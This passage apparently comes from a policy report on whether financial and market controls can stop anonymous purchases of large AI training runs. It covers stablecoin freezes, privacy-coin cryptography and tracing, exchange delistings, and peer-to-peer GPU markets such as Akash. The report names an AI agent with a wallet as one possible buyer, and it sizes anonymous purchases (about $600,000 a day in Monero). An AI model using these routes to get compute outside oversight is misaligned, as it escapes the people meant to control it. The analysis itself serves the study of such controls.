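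Victims may also wait a long time for their money. Two weeks after the Binance theft, the US Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the $2.7 billion that issuers and others had frozen. The government typically then files a forfeiture claim, and a judge decides who is entitled to the funds (Associated Press, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). On 24 November the government was still pursuing $1.1 billion in USDC through the courts (Marquez, *Binance Hack*, 2026).

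The main weakness of freezing is that issuers have difficulty knowing whom to freeze. An issuer can see every transfer of its token on the ledger, but it knows the names only of its direct customers, who are mostly exchanges and institutions. FATF finds that most illicit activity happens later, as the tokens pass between people the issuer has never dealt with. Issuers therefore usually act after the police contact them or a government puts an address on a sanctions list.

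### What the totals count

Tether publishes a running total of its freezes. Estimates of illicit activity come from analysis companies, and official bodies repeat them. One such body is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and does research for them. Its paper *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Aldasoro, Frost and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure for 2024.

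| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $316bn | October 2025 | Market value of all stablecoins, whoever holds them | FATF |
| Over $4.4bn | Up to April 2026 | Everything Tether says it has helped freeze, including $2.1bn in US cases | Tether |
| $2.24bn | 12 months to about mid-2026 | USDT at 4,858 addresses that Tether blocked | EMM Legal |
| $154bn, 84% of it in stablecoins | 2025 | Illicit transactions in all crypto, as estimated by the analysis company Chainalysis | FATF |
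| $51.3bn | 2024 | Transactions of known illicit addresses, leaving out the laundering of money from crimes outside crypto | Aldasoro and colleagues |

Tether's total is out of date because the company froze another $1.57 billion after the Binance theft. That brings the sum to about $6 billion, a quarter of it from one incident. Tether also freezes smaller holdings. The 4,858 addresses held an average of about $460,000 each, well below the cost of a large training run. Some freezes serve governments other than the United States. Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) attributes about $544 million of the total to requests from Turkey.

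Circle's total is less clear because the same Whale Alert item doesn't specify which issuers' freezes its figures include. It mentions about 5,700 blacklisted wallets with roughly $2.5 billion and names both Circle and the analysis company Elliptic. Circle's best-documented action is its freeze of about $800 million in USDC after the Binance theft.

Tether froze $2.24 billion in a year, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $129 billion in illicit stablecoin transactions in 2025. The periods differ and one stolen dollar can appear in several transactions, so this percentage is not exactly the share of illicit money that Tether froze. Even if each dollar had moved ten times, the amount frozen would be less than a fifth of the money involved.

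According to FATF, stablecoins made up about 30 per cent of all blockchain transaction volume in 2025 but 84 per cent of illicit volume. The two percentages come from different analysis companies, so the actual gap may be somewhat different. Still, it suggests that the risk of a freeze has not driven most criminals away from stablecoins. Like other users, they want a steady dollar value and plenty of buyers, and for most of them those advantages seem to outweigh the risk.

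### Getting to bank money

Most sellers of hardware, electricity and labor want bank money, so somebody usually has to convert the coins. Stablecoin issuers typically redeem coins for dollars only for their direct customers. Everyone else sells to a regulated exchange, to another individual through a peer-to-peer platform, or to an over-the-counter (OTC) broker, a dealer who trades privately with clients. Exchanges must identify their customers and, under the travel rule, collect details about transfers to and from unhosted wallets. Many of the OTC brokers in FATF's cases had no licence and asked few questions.

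FATF describes a case from India in which a regulated platform, the last firm in the payment chain, noticed a group of customers who repeatedly deposited USDT, sold it at once and withdrew rupees, and did nothing else with their accounts. Everyone earlier in the chain had missed the pattern. The customers' internet addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several of them shared a device. The platform eventually reached 21 of them, who appeared to be Indians working in or around scam compounds, mostly in Cambodia and Myanmar, and sending wages home. Location data from 241 users also helped identify new compounds.

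In a Canadian case, a drug network bought ether at a regulated exchange, swapped it for stablecoins on decentralized exchanges and sent these to a shell trading company. Some of the money returned to the criminals' bank accounts through a regulated firm as "investment proceeds". Investigators traced the network, but the firm had already paid out because the explanation for the money sounded ordinary. Large exchanges can also let illicit money through, as ICIJ found in the case of Binance and Huione.

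Not every large purchase ends at a regulated firm, because some sellers accept crypto directly and buyers don't have to sell their coins first. FATF cites an assessment by international sanctions monitors that North Korean entities have used USDT in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. It also reports that sanctioned Iranian buyers pay for drone components in crypto, often stablecoins, and that drug gangs use stablecoins to pay overseas suppliers of precursor chemicals.

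Often, though, direct payment just leaves the conversion to the seller. FATF notes that recipients in the drug trade quickly turn stablecoins into local currency or spend them on further production. The exchange that serves such a seller sees an existing customer with income from a sale, and may never learn who the buyer was. It can still catch coins linked to crime, but it is much worse at catching a suspicious buyer.

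The conversion becomes unnecessary if enough people treat stablecoins as money. In countries with weak currencies, people already save in them, and OTC brokers commonly insist on them. A supplier who can pay staff and other suppliers in USDT has little reason to use a bank. It is unclear how common this is. FATF says data on purchases of goods and services with stablecoins is limited, and it cites an analysis in which the European Systemic Risk Board questions how much people use them for payments and attributes most of their growth to crypto trading. The typical seller of servers or electricity still has to pay bills in ordinary money.

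Aldasoro and colleagues propose making better use of the off-ramp by giving coins a compliance score, based on how likely they are to have links to illicit activity. This is possible because a blockchain records the history of every coin. Banks and exchanges could check the score before paying out. The researchers hope people would then avoid accepting coins with a bad history, even in private deals, because these would be hard to cash. The score would apply to particular units of bitcoin, which are traceable somewhat like individual banknotes, and to whole balances on networks such as Ethereum, where coins at one address mix together. It would not show what the buyer intends to do with the money.

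### Do stablecoins make permissionless finance more controllable?

The optimistic view is that people who fled the banks have largely moved into dollar stablecoins that issuers can freeze. The Binance theft is the best evidence for it. Novaknown reports that Circle followed Tether's first freeze by three minutes, so both had acted within 40 minutes of the main sweep. By White's count on the day, Tether froze at least $1.567 billion (89 per cent) of the $1.768 billion in stolen USDT, and Circle froze about $800 million (97 per cent) of $823 million.

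Critics object that freezes are slow, and the record is mixed. Forty minutes is fast by the standards of bank fraud teams, but this theft was easy to notice because billions of dollars were leaving the world's largest exchange. A less conspicuous theft could go unnoticed for days. Even in this case, about $200 million of the USDT escaped Tether's initial freezes. By 7 November the thieves had converted about $175 million of stolen assets into bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

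A stronger objection is that issuers freeze coins only after someone detects a problem. Aldasoro and colleagues accept that issuers have frozen balances in high-profile cases but consider it unrealistic to police billions of everyday transactions that way. FATF likewise calls blocking listed addresses reactive. A theft victim raises the alarm, but when someone uses honestly earned coins to rent chips for a dangerous purpose, there is no victim until much later. The same is true when an AI agent with a wallet does this. Unless the police already suspect the buyer, no one asks the issuer to freeze the coins.

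People can also avoid freezes by switching to assets that are harder to freeze. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* cites the exchange's chief executive as saying that the thieves who robbed Bybit in February 2025 had converted 86 per cent of the stolen ether into bitcoin within a month. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* reports that after Arbitrum froze part of the $292 million stolen from the crypto project KelpDAO in April 2026, the thieves moved the rest through THORChain. FATF expects that Tether's mid-2025 freezes of Iranian addresses may push sanctioned groups toward DAI. It also points to "wrapped" stablecoins, copies that circulate on another blockchain while the originals stay locked up. The issuer's blocklist may not cover holders of the copies.

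But avoiding freezable coins is inconvenient. Bitcoin and ether can lose a tenth of their value in a bad week, and brokers who pay out cash typically demand stablecoins. FATF finds that North Korean launderers often convert stolen money into USDT just before cashing out, which lets Tether freeze it. More than three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). No issuer can freeze those coins, so the thieves may simply be waiting. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told EconoTimes, in *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), that further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time.

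Freezes can help stop large sums reported stolen and funds held by sanctioned groups whose addresses investigators know. In these cases, a stablecoin in a private wallet is easier to stop than cash in a safe. But freezes don't screen purchases, so a buyer who had done nothing to attract attention could pay for a large training run in USDT as easily as in bitcoin.

Issuers could also use an allow-list, which lets tokens move only between addresses whose owners have already proved their identity, whereas a freeze blocks specific addresses. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans to issue a franc stablecoin this way, with banks and crypto firms verifying the holders of unhosted wallets. If the largest stablecoins adopted allow-lists, self-custody would no longer provide anonymity for most of the dollars on blockchains. FATF acknowledges that users who want privacy may leave stablecoins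 altogether. They could still use bitcoin and ether, although anyone can follow those payments on the public ledger.

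## Privacy coins and the size of their market

A privacy coin, unlike bitcoin and ether, hides the sender, receiver or amount of a payment. The two largest are Monero (XMR) and Zcash (ZEC). Either could hide who paid for a cluster of AI chips, if the buyer could get enough of the coin and the seller would accept it.

### Why a public ledger is not anonymous

Bitcoin is pseudonymous, so an address works like a pen name. Suppose Alice buys 1 bitcoin at a regulated exchange, withdraws it to address A and later pays 0.3 bitcoin to a shop at address B. Bitcoin wallets spend a coin whole, so hers sends the remaining 0.7 as change to C, a new address she controls. Everyone can see that A sent 0.3 to B and 0.7 to C.

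The exchange knows that A is Alice's, so police with access to its records can connect her to the purchase. They can also guess that C holds her change and watch what she does with it. If she later spends coins from C and another address, D, in one transaction, D is probably hers too, because the transaction needs the keys to both addresses. Identifying the owner of one address can therefore expose years of payments.

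### How Monero hides a payment

Monero relies on elliptic curve arithmetic, in which multiplying a fixed public point G by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

One-time addresses hide the receiver. Bob publishes two public keys, A = aG and B = bG, and keeps the numbers a and b secret. To pay him, Alice's wallet picks a random number r, publishes R = rG and sends the coins to a new address:

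P = hash(rA) · G + B

A hash is a function that scrambles its input into an unpredictable number. Alice can compute rA because she knows r. Bob can compute aR, which is the same value because both equal arG. His wallet can therefore identify P as his and work out its secret key. Everyone else sees an address that has never appeared before and has no visible connection to Bob.

The wallet hides the amount v by publishing a commitment, C = xG + vH, where H is a second public point and x is a random number that masks v. Commitments can be added and subtracted. Ignoring the fee, if Alice spends a coin worth 10 XMR, pays Bob 3 and returns 7 to herself, then 10 − 3 − 7 = 0 and the H part cancels out. Computers on the network can check that the payment balances without access to any of the three numbers. An extra proof rules out negative amounts, which would let people create money.

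Ring signatures hide the sender. Alice's wallet picks 15 coins from other people's past transactions and adds her own, making a ring of 16. Her signature proves that she has the key to one of them, without revealing which. The wallet also publishes a "key image", a number computed from the real coin's secret key. The same coin always produces the same key image, so the network can reject any attempt to spend it twice.

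An observer of this payment sees 16 possible source coins, two new addresses and a small fee, but can't tell which address is Bob's. Someone tracing a coin back through two payments faces up to 256 possible origins.

Monero's developers plan to replace the rings with full-chain membership proofs, which would hide the coin being spent among all the coins ever recorded on Monero's ledger, well over 100 million, instead of among 16. EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* gives two of the developers' reasons: rings can be analyzed statistically, and they cause difficulties when the network replaces its most recent blocks. A replaced block can contain decoys that other people's payments refer to, which makes those payments invalid.

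The upgrade was not live as of 20 October 2026 and had no activation date. In April a developer asked Monero's community fund for 500 XMR to pay for a three-phase audit of the cryptography, the data structure that holds the coins, and the network's rules for accepting transactions. Tests on a trial network are to run alongside the audit.

### How Zcash hides a payment

Zcash offers both public and private payments. Its transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's, while its shielded addresses use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

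For each shielded coin, the ledger stores only a commitment to the coin's value and owner. To spend one, the wallet proves that the coin's commitment is on the ledger, that the spender has the right key, and that the amounts balance. It also publishes a serial number called a nullifier, which stops anyone from spending the coin again but can't be matched to the commitment. To an observer, the spent coin could be any coin ever created in that shielded pool, so Zcash already has something close to what Monero is trying to build.

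If Alice pays Bob 3 ZEC from one shielded address to another, an observer sees that a payment took place and what fee she paid. But suppose she moves 10.4173 ZEC from a transparent address into the shielded pool, and an hour later almost exactly that amount comes out to another transparent address. Both amounts are public, so an observer can guess that the two transfers are linked.

| Payment | Sender | Receiver | Amount |
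|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Visible address | Visible address | Visible |
| Monero | One of 16 possible coins | New one-time address | Hidden |
| Zcash, transparent | Visible address | Visible address | Visible |
| Zcash, into the shielded pool | Visible address | Hidden | Visible |
| Zcash, out of the shielded pool | Hidden | Visible address | Visible |
| Zcash, fully shielded | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

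In late 2025 nearly 5 million ZEC, or about 30 per cent of Zcash's supply, was shielded. The other 70 per cent or so was as easy to trace as bitcoin. As the shielded share grows, there are more coins that a shielded payment could have come from.

### What tracing research has found

Most successful tracing has exploited the behaviour of users and wallets rather than flaws in the cryptography. In Monero's first years, users could spend coins without any decoys. Researchers knew those coins had been spent, so they could rule them out wherever they appeared as decoys in other rings. If only one candidate remained in a ring, it had to be the real coin, and they could then rule it out in other rings too. Malte Möser and colleagues reported in 2018 that this elimination identified the real coin in about 62 per cent of cases where the sender had used decoys. Guessing that the newest coin in the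 ring was the real one was right about 80 per cent of the time.

These rates no longer apply to new payments. Monero made decoys compulsory, enlarged the rings in steps and changed how wallets choose decoys so that their ages look more like those of coins people spend. But payments made before the changes remain on the ledger and are still as traceable as they were, which suggests that today's payments may not stay private.

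More recent research examines the network that carries the transactions. TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025* describes a study with academic researchers in which 14 to 15 per cent of the reachable computers on Monero's network departed from its standard behaviour, for example in their timing. A few hosting providers hosted many of these computers. Someone who runs enough of them may be able to see where a transaction first appeared, and so learn roughly who sent it. The study did not identify the operators or show that they had traced anyone, and some of the computers may simply run old software. Full-chain proofs would not prevent this kind of tracing, because they change only what is on the ledger.

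In 2018, George Kappos and colleagues found that Zcash's miners and founders accounted for much of the traffic through its shielded pool and moved coins in recognisable patterns. Excluding their coins reduced the activity among which other users could hide by about 69 per cent. Zcash has since introduced new pools, let miners receive rewards directly at shielded addresses, and made shielded payments practical on phones. That 69 per cent figure is therefore out of date, but amounts are still public whenever coins enter or leave a pool.

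### Market value and what people can convert

Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so a trade of a few hundred dollars can set the price used to value millions of coins that nobody was trying to sell. Monero has about 18.5 million coins and Zcash about 17 million. Zcash traded above $1,200 in October 2026 and near $800 in early December, so its market value fell from over $20 billion to about $14 billion, but this doesn't mean that investors withdrew the difference.

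Monero's price fell from $525.36 to $446.54 in less than five hours on 26 November, when the exchange KuCoin announced that it would stop trading the coin. The fall cut Monero's market value by about $1.5 billion, to a little over $8 billion. Belov (2026) reports in *Monero’s Delisting Nightmare Continues* that KuCoin's market for trading Monero against USDT, the most active Monero market, handled only about $62.6 million in trades over 24 hours.

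A privacy coin can have a higher market value than another and still trade less. When both prices were lower, the live price display on Coinspeaker's *Monero (XMR), ZCash (ZEC) and Other Privacy Coins Face Highest Delisting* (2024) showed a market value of $6.76 billion for Monero and $4.47 billion for Zcash. But Zcash's daily volume was $648 million, about six times Monero's $105 million.

The published depth figures for privacy coins are old. Kaiko, which sells crypto market data, published *the fraught future of privacy tokens* before the largest delistings. Daily volume for the main privacy coins had already fallen to around $100 million from a peak of nearly $3 billion, but depth, measured as the value of orders within 0.1 per cent of the current price, had risen over the year. Binance had the most depth, followed by Kraken, an American exchange.

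That improvement did not last. After the exchange OKX removed several privacy coins in January 2024, Kaiko put their liquidity at $5 million, a record low, according to crypto.news' *Market liquidity for Monero, Zcash hits all-time low, data shows*. Binance, which had been the deepest market, delisted Monero the following month.

### The April 2025 swap

The best test of Monero's market depth came in April 2025, when a suspected hacker swapped about $330 million in stolen bitcoin for Monero through at least six exchanges. The victim had held more than 3,000 bitcoin since 2017. DL News' *Monero’s XMR soars as suspected hacker purchases $330m* reports that the price jumped 38 per cent to $317, its highest since 2021. ZachXBT, the pseudonymous investigator who spotted the transfers, put the jump at 50 per cent. Prices differed between exchanges that night, which may explain the gap. By Monday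 the price had fallen to around $280, 22 per cent above its level before the jump.

DL News' figures imply that Monero started at about $230, which gave it a market value of a little over $4 billion. The thief was trying to buy Monero worth roughly 8 per cent of that. At the peak, the purchases had added about $1.6 billion to Monero's market value, nearly five times the amount spent.

If the price rose steadily from $230 to $317 while the thief's orders went through, the thief paid about $273 per coin on average, and the $330 million bought 16 per cent fewer coins than it would have at the starting price. That is a loss of about $50 million, before exchange fees, which ZachXBT expected to reach several million dollars. He thought no ordinary buyer would trade so inefficiently.

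Smaller sums are much easier to convert. The $18 million needed to rent 10,000 H100s for a month is about a twentieth of what the thief swapped. Spread evenly over the month, it comes to $600,000 a day, or about 1 per cent of the volume on KuCoin's main Monero market just before it closed.

### The delistings

Exchanges in South Korea began dropping Monero in 2019. Huobi started removing privacy coins in September 2022. OKX and Binance followed in early 2024, and Kraken stopped trading Monero for customers in the European Economic Area that October. Kaiko counted 60 privacy coin delistings in 2024 by early October, the most since 2021, and TRM Labs mentions reports that 73 exchanges delisted Monero in 2025. A European ban on these coins at regulated firms, due in 2027, gives exchanges there another reason to delist them.

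The latest delistings came in November 2026. MEXC ended spot trading in Monero on the 17th, and KuCoin gave its customers four days' notice that trading would stop on the 30th. KuCoin cited its own policies and named no law. It also stopped accepting Monero as collateral for some loans, so some borrowers had to find other collateral or risk losing their positions. Belov's prices come from Kraken's dollar market, so at least one large regulated exchange still traded the coin outside Europe.

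Delisting can apparently make a coin harder to sell, but it seems to lower the price only for a while. Renwick and Gleasure (2026), in *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?*, compared Monero's price after Binance's decision with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other assets that had tracked Monero's price beforehand. Monero fell significantly below the mix and did not immediately recover. But by November 2026 its price was about twice what it had been just before the April 2025 swap, despite all the delistings in between.

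Much of the trading moved to companies that ask customers for less information. By 2024 two lightly regulated exchanges, Poloniex and YoBit, handled nearly 40 per cent of trading in the top privacy coins, up from 18 per cent in 2021, according to Kaiko figures reported by Coinspeaker. Traders there often wanted to trade more than the available orders allowed. Trading also moved to swap services, which exchange one coin for another from their own stock or through partners. Crowdfund Insider's *Monero (XMR) Trading Now More Fragmented after Crypto Exchange Delistings* explains that these services don't share a single pool, so two of them can quote different amounts of Monero for the same payment at the same moment.

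Monero's blockchain can't run a trading pool like Uniswap's, but people can still trade Monero without a company by using atomic swaps. In a swap between bitcoin and Monero, both traders lock up their coins, and claiming the bitcoin reveals a secret number that unlocks the Monero. Neither trader has to trust the other or a middleman, but each swap needs a willing partner and takes longer than an order on an exchange. Peer-to-peer websites match trading partners, but LocalMonero, the best known, closed in 2024.

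### Who uses the coins

Privacy has ordinary uses. A company that pays salaries from a public address lets its staff see what their colleagues earn and its competitors see what it pays suppliers. Someone whose holdings are visible is an easier target for robbers. Opposition groups need donations that a hostile government can't trace to the donors, and a person leaving an abusive partner may need to hide where they spend money. Jerry Brito of Coin Center, an American advocacy group for crypto users, argued in 2019 that an open society needs electronic money as private as cash, because people who must pay through intermediaries can be watched and cut off. Both coins also let a holder give an accountant or tax office a viewing key, which reveals incoming payments without giving any power to spend. The holder decides who gets the key, which is a weakness from the authorities' point of view.

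The evidence on criminal use is mixed. Ransomware gangs often ask for Monero and may offer a discount for it, but TRM Labs finds that victims overwhelmingly pay in bitcoin, which is easier to get in large amounts. In CoinDesk's *It's Back to Bitcoin for Darknet Markets After Monero's Binance Delisting*, Eric Jardine of Chainalysis says that bitcoin payments to darknet markets, the hidden websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods, rose significantly after the major delistings. But TRM Labs found that 48 per cent of the darknet markets launched in 2025 accepted only Monero, a sharp increase.

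Both findings could be true, because TRM Labs counted new markets, many of which may be small, while Jardine measured payments across existing ones. Chainalysis can measure the value of bitcoin payments but not of Monero payments, so its figures can't show whether Monero use fell. The number of Monero transactions is public, and TRM Labs finds it has stayed above its pre-2022 level.

### Isolation or lost sight?

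Supporters of delisting say it isolates privacy coins. Ransom victims' reliance on bitcoin is good evidence for this, as is the amount of money the thief lost in one night in April 2025. TRM Labs also found that Monero's price was recently about two and a half times as volatile as bitcoin's or ether's, which makes it risky to keep a large sum in Monero.

Critics reply that only regulated exchanges could record who bought Monero, when and how much. Monero's ledger shows none of this, so when a customer moves to an offshore exchange, investigators can no longer get records of their purchases. TRM Labs suggests that most people who still use Monero want its privacy enough to accept the extra trouble. If so, delisting has driven away casual buyers more than the people investigators want to find.

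The critics are right about the lost records but overstate how much investigators lose. Most people enter Monero from bitcoin or a stablecoin, and that side of the swap is still public. ZachXBT followed the stolen bitcoin to the exchanges within hours, and investigators could then ask those companies for records, though an offshore company may keep few records or refuse to share them. The money became untraceable only once it was converted to Monero. Kraken and the remaining exchanges can still identify customers who deposit Monero, even if they can't see where it came from.

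For someone renting chips, delisting mostly adds cost and delay. It is a serious obstacle to converting hundreds of millions of dollars quickly, but probably not to converting $18 million over a month. A buyer at that scale would still struggle to stay private, because hiding depends on other people moving similar sums. In a market that trades around $100 million a day, someone repeatedly converting $600,000 into Monero and back would be fairly conspicuous to the companies making the swaps. Paying the owner of the chips directly in Monero would avoid the conversion back, but leave the owner with a coin that can lose 15 per cent of its value in an afternoon.

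## Peer-to-peer GPU markets and how much they can supply

Someone with cryptocurrency still has to find GPUs to rent and an owner who accepts it. Owners on peer-to-peer GPU markets range from hosting companies to people with a gaming PC. Akash, built by the American company Overclock Labs, is the easiest of these markets to study because its orders and payments appear on a public blockchain.

### One rental, step by step

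An owner, or "provider", lists a machine by registering its location and hardware on the blockchain and running software that watches for orders. A rental then goes through these steps, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*:

1. The buyer writes a file that describes the program to run, the chips and memory it needs, and the highest acceptable price.
2. The buyer posts an order and puts a deposit of at least $5 or so into escrow, an account that pays out only under the blockchain's rules.
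3. Providers' software bids for the job automatically. Bids usually arrive within two minutes, and bidding closes after about five.
4. The buyer accepts a bid. This creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the machine.
5. The buyer sends the full instructions directly to the provider, so they never appear on the blockchain. The provider's machine downloads the program as a container (a package with everything the program needs) and starts it, typically within a minute.
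6. The escrow account pays the provider each time the network adds a block, about every six seconds.
7. The lease ends when either side closes it or the deposit runs out. The buyer gets back whatever is left.

In the documentation's example, three bids work out to $5.10, $5.40 and $5.52 an hour. A buyer who accepted the lowest and deposited $51 could run the job for ten hours, or stop after eight and get $10.20 back. Because the money moves every few seconds, the provider never works on credit, and a buyer whose machine fails can close the lease without losing much.

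Buyers on Akash used to pay with a version of the stablecoin USDC. Since March 2026, their money has bought Akash's coin, AKT, which the network destroys in exchange for a dollar-priced credit. Providers earn the credit and can turn it back into AKT. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* explains that the aim was to create demand for AKT. As a side effect, a buyer who pays in AKT from a private wallet no longer depends on a stablecoin issuer that could freeze the payment.

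### Markets with a company in the middle

Vast.ai is an ordinary company that runs a GPU marketplace. Owners set a price, and buyers choose from a list or bid for cheaper time that a higher bidder can interrupt. The company holds buyers' prepaid credit and pays the owners, tasks that the blockchain handles on Akash.

Io.net, Render and Aethir fall somewhere between Akash and Vast.ai. Each has its own crypto token, but a company or foundation runs its main website and decides much of what happens there. Io.net groups chips from different owners into clusters. Render started by matching artists who needed 3D images with people who had spare graphics cards. Aethir gets its supply mostly from businesses with data-center hardware and has rented out much of it for cloud gaming.

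Hyperbolic is a broker that connects buyers to about 30 "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026). More than 300 providers sell GPU capacity, and a team that wants 128 H100s for six weeks may have to negotiate with several of them. Hyperbolic offers one interface instead, and plans to let customers resell time they don't need. The chips are in professional data centers, and at least two companies know about each rental.

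### Who can refuse a buyer

Akash's blockchain accepts any correctly signed order that comes with a deposit. Validators could leave out someone's transactions, as they can on any network, and token holders can change the rules by vote. Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that token holders voted overwhelmingly in late 2026 to abandon Akash's blockchain and move the market to Solana. After the move, Solana's validators will decide which transactions get through.

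Many buyers never deal with the blockchain themselves because they use Akash Console, a website where customers can sign up with an email address and pay by card. Card users accounted for over 85 per cent of spending on Console when Akash Network's *Console Split* (2026) proposed separating them from customers who pay from a crypto wallet. Card payments go through the payment company Stripe, which also supplies the invoices, according to Akash Network's *Console*. Most spending on Console therefore comes from people whose banks know who they are.

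Wallet users now have a separate program, Console Air, with "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". Buyers can run it on their own computers, so a website operator cannot turn them away. Hardware providers can still refuse them, since the providers' software decides whether to bid on each order, as Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* describes, and providers can also end a lease early. But each order comes from an address with no name attached, so providers have little basis for refusing it.

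A provider that keeps its servers in someone else's data center depends on the landlord for power and a network connection. The landlord can cut these off but normally knows only the provider, not the provider's customers. People who rent out GPUs from home depend on their internet provider in the same way. On Akash, they also agree to Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026), a contract with a company subject to court orders.

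Company marketplaces typically ask customers for promises about who they are. According to ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, Runpod, a competitor of Vast.ai, has customers declare that they are not on American sanctions lists or in an embargoed country, and it can suspend anyone who breaches the declaration. The declaration does not itself prove who the customer is.

| Route | What the buyer gives | Who can refuse, apart from the hardware's owner and its data center |
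|---|---|---|
| Akash, through Console Air | A crypto wallet | Blockchain validators, in principle |
| Akash, through the main Console | Email address and card | Overclock Labs, Stripe |
| Io.net, Render or Aethir | An account or a business contract | The site's operator, any payment firm |
| Vast.ai | An account and prepaid credit | Vast.ai, the payment firm |
| Runpod | An account and a sanctions declaration | Runpod, the payment firm |
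| Hyperbolic | An account or a contract | Hyperbolic, the payment firm |

Akash plans to open a forward market that will sell GPU time one or more months ahead at a fixed price, in contracts that specify the grade of chip, the region and the month. Bacudo (2026), in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*, reports that a pilot for certified participants will start in the first quarter of 2027 and that Akash expects to open the market more widely in the second quarter. During the pilot, buyers will therefore need approval to reserve a large block of chips in advance, but not to rent a single chip for immediate use.

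### Proving that a machine is real

People who rent out GPUs have a reason to exaggerate what they own. Io.net ran into this problem in April 2024, shortly before it was due to give tokens to owners who had connected GPUs. The machines reported their own hardware, so an owner could earn more by making a cheap computer report an expensive chip, or by inventing computers. After io.net added a computing test and other security changes, its count of active GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000. Some of the missing GPUs were in real machines running outdated software, so the drop overstates the number of fakes, but the earlier total was still useless as a measure of capacity.

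The network tests a machine by regularly sending it a new puzzle that only a fast GPU can solve before the deadline. It has to send the puzzles to different listings at the same moment, because otherwise one fast GPU could pass the test for two of them.

Akash has relied more on human auditors. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that buyers can restrict an order to audited providers. Its audit guide requires a provider to have at least 64 processor cores and a connection of 500 megabits per second in each direction, which rules out most homes. Akash Network's newer design, AEP-86, has five levels of verification, the lowest of which is open to anyone. Auditors must post a bond, which they can lose if they vouch for a machine that doesn't exist.

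Newer chips can also provide cryptographic proof of what they are. Nvidia puts a secret key inside the chip, which uses it to sign a statement about its model, firmware and settings. The buyer's software checks the signature against Nvidia's records. Red Hat (2026) explains that this "attestation" confirms that a GPU is genuine and in a known secure state. An owner can't fake a GPU's identity by editing a text field, as GPU owners on io.net could.

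None of this proves that the machine did the work correctly. A proposal to Akash's token holders, hosted by Polkachu, distinguishes verifying that a GPU exists and is allocated to the network from verifying that it ran a given program as instructed. The simplest way to verify that the program ran correctly is to run the same job on another machine and compare the answers, but this doubles the cost. Checking a random sample of jobs costs less and catches persistent cheats, though it may miss someone who cheats rarely.

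### Hiding the job from the machine's owner

Buyers, in turn, have to worry about providers, because whoever controls a server can normally read everything in its memory, including a model's weights and the requests people send to it. Osuri admits in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that buyers used to rely on a provider's reputation, on audits, and on the hope that operators had no time or reason to look. Osuri founded Akash and has an interest in selling confidential compute as the replacement, but he is fairly open about its limits.

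The replacement is confidential computing. The job runs in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the processor encrypts the job's memory with a key the machine's owner cannot access. Data sent between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted. A buyer on Akash can request this by adding one line to the order.

A buyer who requests a sealed environment needs signed attestations from both the processor and the GPU to prove that they got one. Osuri writes that Akash is still building the tools to make this check a routine part of a rental. Akash Network's documentation labels the feature experimental, and few providers offer it yet, so a buyer may receive no bids. Nvidia's H100 and H200 generation of chips also has two problems that its later Blackwell chips fix. Data moves into a protected GPU at only about 4 gigabytes per second, which makes a large model slow to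 load, and the fast links between GPUs carry unencrypted data, which is a problem for any model too big for one chip.

A TEE also does little to stop an owner from physically tampering with the machine. Flashbots, a research group that uses the technology, explains that TEE designers generally treat physical attacks as out of scope. The buyer therefore still has to trust whoever houses the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract secret keys using cheap equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory. This is a bigger problem for a market of anonymous owners than for a guarded data center. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain around such hardware, answers "No, but I believe we can get there" to the question of whether a decentralized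 TEE network could be trusted with a billion dollars.

Confidential computing would make misuse harder for a conscientious GPU owner to spot. The owner could still see how long a job ran, how much power it drew and how much data it sent, but not what the model was doing. Major clouds also sell this protection, so it isn't unique to peer-to-peer markets.

### Chips claimed, verified and rentable

Io.net's figure of 600,000 GPUs counted claimed chips, and far fewer passed its test. Buyers can rent even fewer today, because some verified chips are busy or offline. Aethir has advertised more than 400,000 "GPU containers", but a container is a unit of service and not necessarily a whole AI chip. Even if the figure is accurate, buyers can't tell from it how many H100s they could get.

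Akash's numbers are easier to check. The table's figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from the research company Messari, as TokenPost reported them, and the rest come from Akash itself or a snapshot of its network statistics.

| Measure | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs "deployed" | 2025 | Over 1,000 | Akash Network |
| Average GPU use | 2025 | 60% | Akash Network |
| GPUs on offer, average | January to March 2026 | 334 | TokenPost |
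| GPUs in use, average | January to March 2026 | 84 | TokenPost |
| Active providers, average | January to March 2026 | 58 | TokenPost |
| Rental revenue | January to March 2026 | $253,250 | TokenPost |
| GPUs available | May 2026 | 217 | AMBCrypto |

On average, about 250 GPUs of all types were free to rent. Messari gives the share in use as 33.7 per cent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 per cent. Messari seems to have divided the number in use by the number idle (84 by 250) instead of by the total, since the same calculation reproduces its percentage for CPUs.

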